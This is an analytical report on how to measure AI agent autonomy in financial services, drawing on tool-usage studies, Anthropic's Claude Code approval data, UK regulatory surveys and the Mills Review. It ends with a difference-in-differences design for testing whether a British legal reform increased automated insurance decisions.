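In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools made for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perceiving (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and acting (changing something, such as by sending an email or a payment). Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total tool use.

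"Use" here is an estimate from downloads, which were available for about a quarter of the tools. A download doesn't show that an agent called the tool. Software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads, and the data leave out private tools, such as an insurer's internal connection to its policy system. Stein also notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how it is configured, not on its tools. An agent with a payment tool may have to wait for a signature before each payment. So the rise to 65 percent is evidence that agents can do more, but not that people sign off on fewer of their actions.

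The method's main advantage is speed. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, Anthropic added its own in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. Stein tested the approach with the British government's financial authorities to track tools that let agents carry out financial transactions. A regulator could detect the spread of payment agents well before firms reported them in a survey.

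AI companies can see much more, because agents run on their systems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, looked at how long Claude Code works before it stops. Among the longest-running sessions, this time nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, users' choices limited autonomy more than the models' capability did, at least for some coding tasks.

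However, session length is a poor substitute for an automation rate. An agent may spend 45 minutes preparing a proposal that a person then rejects, while a rules engine issues a life policy in two seconds with nobody involved.

Approvals are a more direct measure. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic worries about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But many of the commands were presumably harmless, so even attentive users would have approved most of them. As with underwriters' override rates, a high approval rate could therefore reflect good proposals, inattentive reviewers, or both.

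Anthropic then changed the product it was measuring. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check, rather than the user, would review each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. An October update extended this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. The company says that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Anyone who tracks autonomy by counting human approvals will see it rise sharply in the week of such a change, even though users may not have decided anything. An insurer that buys its underwriting software could see the same rise after a supplier's update, so the log should record the software's version and settings.

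Another approach is to compare the hours agents and people work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some built tools to monitor the agents instead.

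That calculation is useful for regulated decisions because it can show that the claimed reviews were impossible, even without click records. The hypothetical life insurer's underwriters need 160 hours to check their 1,600 finished proposals. If the staff rota shows only 100 hours for the job, either some files went unread or the reviews were shorter than the insurer says.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced all of these studies of it, and they mostly concern programmers or Anthropic's own employees, who have no duty to consider each case. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the usage data, and that their published analyses often address the labs' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies but still ran the data collection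 for them.

### Surveys of financial firms

Britain has the best-known series of surveys on automated decisions in finance, but it changed its questions between the last two rounds.

The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA received responses from 118 firms, including 19 insurers. It found some automated decision-making in 55 percent of AI uses and full autonomy in 2 percent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gives a figure of 24 percent for "semi-autonomous" uses, in which the system makes a range of decisions on its own but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Read literally, this means 24 percent of the 55 percent, or about 13 percent of all uses, but it could also mean 24 percent of all uses.

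These are shares of uses, not decisions. A model that prices a million motor policies a year counts once, and so does a tool that helps three lawyers search contracts. Fully autonomous uses could be 2 percent of the list and still account for most of the decisions.

The results of the next round, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. This time 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the shares of those 105 firms that used agents in each way:

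- 80 percent used them for decision support;
- 46 percent let them carry out actions within predefined rules;
- 22 percent gave them conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions;
- 2 percent gave them broad autonomy, with limited human involvement in real time.

The shares add up to 150 percent, so firms could evidently choose more than one answer.

The two figures of 2 percent don't show whether anything changed in two years, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses of every kind, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. For example, an older pricing model that issues every motor quote by itself isn't an agent, so it would appear in the first survey but not in the second survey's answers about agents.

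The share of firms using AI rose from 75 to 86 percent, but the regulators warned that differences in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison. A changing mix of firms causes the same problem here as a changing mix of products. Following the same firms from one round to the next would help.

No more than 9 percent of the firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of several sensitive activities, including executing trades, starting payments and approving customer outcomes, which is the closest of these to underwriting. Although 94 percent had a firm-wide AI policy, only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. A firm that doesn't monitor its systems will struggle to report accurately how autonomous they are.

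For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 628 financial institutions, technology suppliers and public authorities across 151 jurisdictions. It found that 81 percent of firms were adopting AI and that 40 percent had reached the more advanced stages of scaling or transformation. According to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, more than half were experimenting with agents but only about 21 percent had moved beyond pilots. CCAF doubts that "traditional manual oversight" suits this technology, because errors become harder to detect when decision-making is more automated.

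The Cambridge stages describe how widely a firm has deployed AI, which is different from how much the AI does alone. A bank that gives all 50,000 employees a tool for summarising emails has scaled AI without automating any decisions about customers. An insurer with one small program that refuses travel policies by itself has automated such decisions without deploying AI widely.

### The Mills Review

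The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior official there, to consider how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) uses the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and expects many firms to move from having people operate AI as a tool towards having them approve or observe its work, though he doesn't expect every use to move that far. His third recommendation is that the FCA consider tracking this shift and working out where existing rules on accountability and consumer protection need clarification. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt it.

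A regulator would learn far more from tracking the roles over several years than from asking who uses AI. But the review describes the middle role inconsistently. In its summary, the AI compares options and recommends, "while the human decides", but in its diagram of the same role, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. For a regulated decision, only the first arrangement meets the legal requirement that a person decide the case. Two firms with identical underwriting software could report different levels, and a firm's reported level could change just because it used the other description.

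The recommendation also doesn't specify a unit to count. The FCA could record roles by firm, by AI system or by class of decision, but only recording by class of decision would show how many refusals a person considered. If the FCA also collected the number of cases in each class, it could calculate automation rates and hold the mix of cases constant.

Mills also cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would take, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A regulator should track this measure of capability separately from the roles, because a gap between what systems can do and what firms let them do is the sign that caution or law is holding automation back.

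### Why firms say "decision support"

An insurer has several reasons to describe its software as supporting decisions instead of making them. In Britain and the EU, the label suggests that the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. In the United States, it can help the insurer argue for lighter controls under the NAIC bulletin. Customers and journalists may also react better to a firm whose experts use AI than to one whose AI turns people down.

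Many firms probably believe that their software is decision support, as most of the employers who talked to the ICO about recruitment did. The person who answers a survey may also have bought the software as decision support and never watched employees use it.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes how the label can be formally true but misleading. A credit officer who studies a risk score has the authority to decide, but the system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default.

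Suppose an insurer's "decision support" tool makes 10,000 proposals. Underwriters accept 9,900 of them, including 6,000 that they approve within five seconds without opening a record. The insurer's nominal automation rate is zero, but its effective rate is about 60 percent. It could honestly tick only "decision support" in the British survey. An insurer that openly let software issue half its policies and had underwriters study the rest would look much more automated in the survey.

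Labels can overstate autonomy too. Mills observes that firms increasingly call older rules-based workflows "agentic", although these involve little autonomy. A firm may therefore describe the same product as an autonomous agent to investors and as decision support to its regulator.

Instead of relying on labels, a survey could use Baum and Laux's test and ask whether the policy or refusal goes out if the employee does nothing. If it doesn't, the survey should also ask how often employees change the proposal and how long they typically spend on it. Mills notes that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on a model, and he wants firms to decide how to record reviewers' challenges. Such records would let firms answer the survey from data instead of memory.

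### Testing whether the law binds

Britain's February 2026 reform makes it possible to test whether a legal limit was holding automation back. British motor insurers no longer have to qualify for one of the old exceptions before software alone makes a significant decision about a customer, while Irish insurers still do. If the old rule limited automation, its use should now increase more among British insurers than among Irish ones.

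The existing surveys can't settle this because their questions changed between 2024 and 2026, participation was voluntary, and there was no Irish comparison. The 2024 survey did come before the change and the 2026 survey after it, since *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) encouraged firms to complete the 2026 survey by 31 July.

A better test would use case logs from insurers that sell motor policies in both countries, from two years before the change to two years after. Ordinary quotes are no use, because software priced nearly all of them already. Researchers should look at the decisions where people still had a role, such as refusals, cancellations and unusual cars, and calculate effective automation with a constant mix. Then:

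effect of the reform = (British rate after − British rate before) − (Irish rate after − Irish rate before)

Suppose effective automation of these decisions rises from 60 to 72 percent in Britain and from 58 to 65 percent in Ireland. Of Britain's 12-point rise, 7 points would probably have happened without the reform, as they did in Ireland. The estimated effect of the reform is therefore 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, so researchers should first check that they did so in the two years before the reform. If automation was already rising faster in Britain, researchers would mistake an older trend for an effect of the law.

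The logs allow a sharper comparison between two groups of British insurers. Some had kept underwriters on these cases specifically to stay outside the old ban, while others had automated them and relied on the customer's contract or consent. The reform let the first group drop the review but changed much less for the second. If the law had been holding automation back, the rise should be concentrated in the first group.

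It would also help to compare motor insurance with lines that the reform should not have affected. The data protection rules never covered insurance for companies as such, and British life insurers still face restrictions on health data. If automation rose as much in those lines as in motor insurance, something other than the reform was probably responsible.

Several things could still distort the result:

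- **Early movers.** Parliament passed the act in 2025, so some insurers may have changed their systems before it took effect. Researchers could leave out the months between the two dates.
- **Better software.** AI improved quickly during 2026, and an insurer might introduce a new model in Britain first because it has more customers there.
- **Relabelling.** The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 made it clearer that a glance at a file isn't meaningful involvement. An insurer that took this seriously would start to report some supposedly human decisions as automated, and its nominal rate would rise without any change in the work. Auditors therefore need to apply one standard to old and new cases.
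- **Shared systems.** A group that runs one program for both countries may not bother to change it for Britain alone. It might also prepare its Irish business for the EU's proposed loosening of Article 22. Either would make the reform's effect look smaller than it was.

The small number of insurers is also a problem. Ten companies might supply five million applications, but one manager can change a setting and affect half a million of them at once. The evidence is therefore closer to ten independent observations than to five million, and an effect of 5 points could easily be chance.

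A result of zero could mean that insurers keep people on these cases because the software isn't good enough or because they prefer to. It could also mean that insurers had ignored the old ban and had nothing to change. If the older logs show refusals that software issued before February 2026 with no recorded exception, that would suggest insurers had ignored the ban.

The FCA could collect the British data as part of the monitoring that Mills recommends. For the comparison group, it would need the cooperation of the Central Bank of Ireland or of insurers that operate in both countries.
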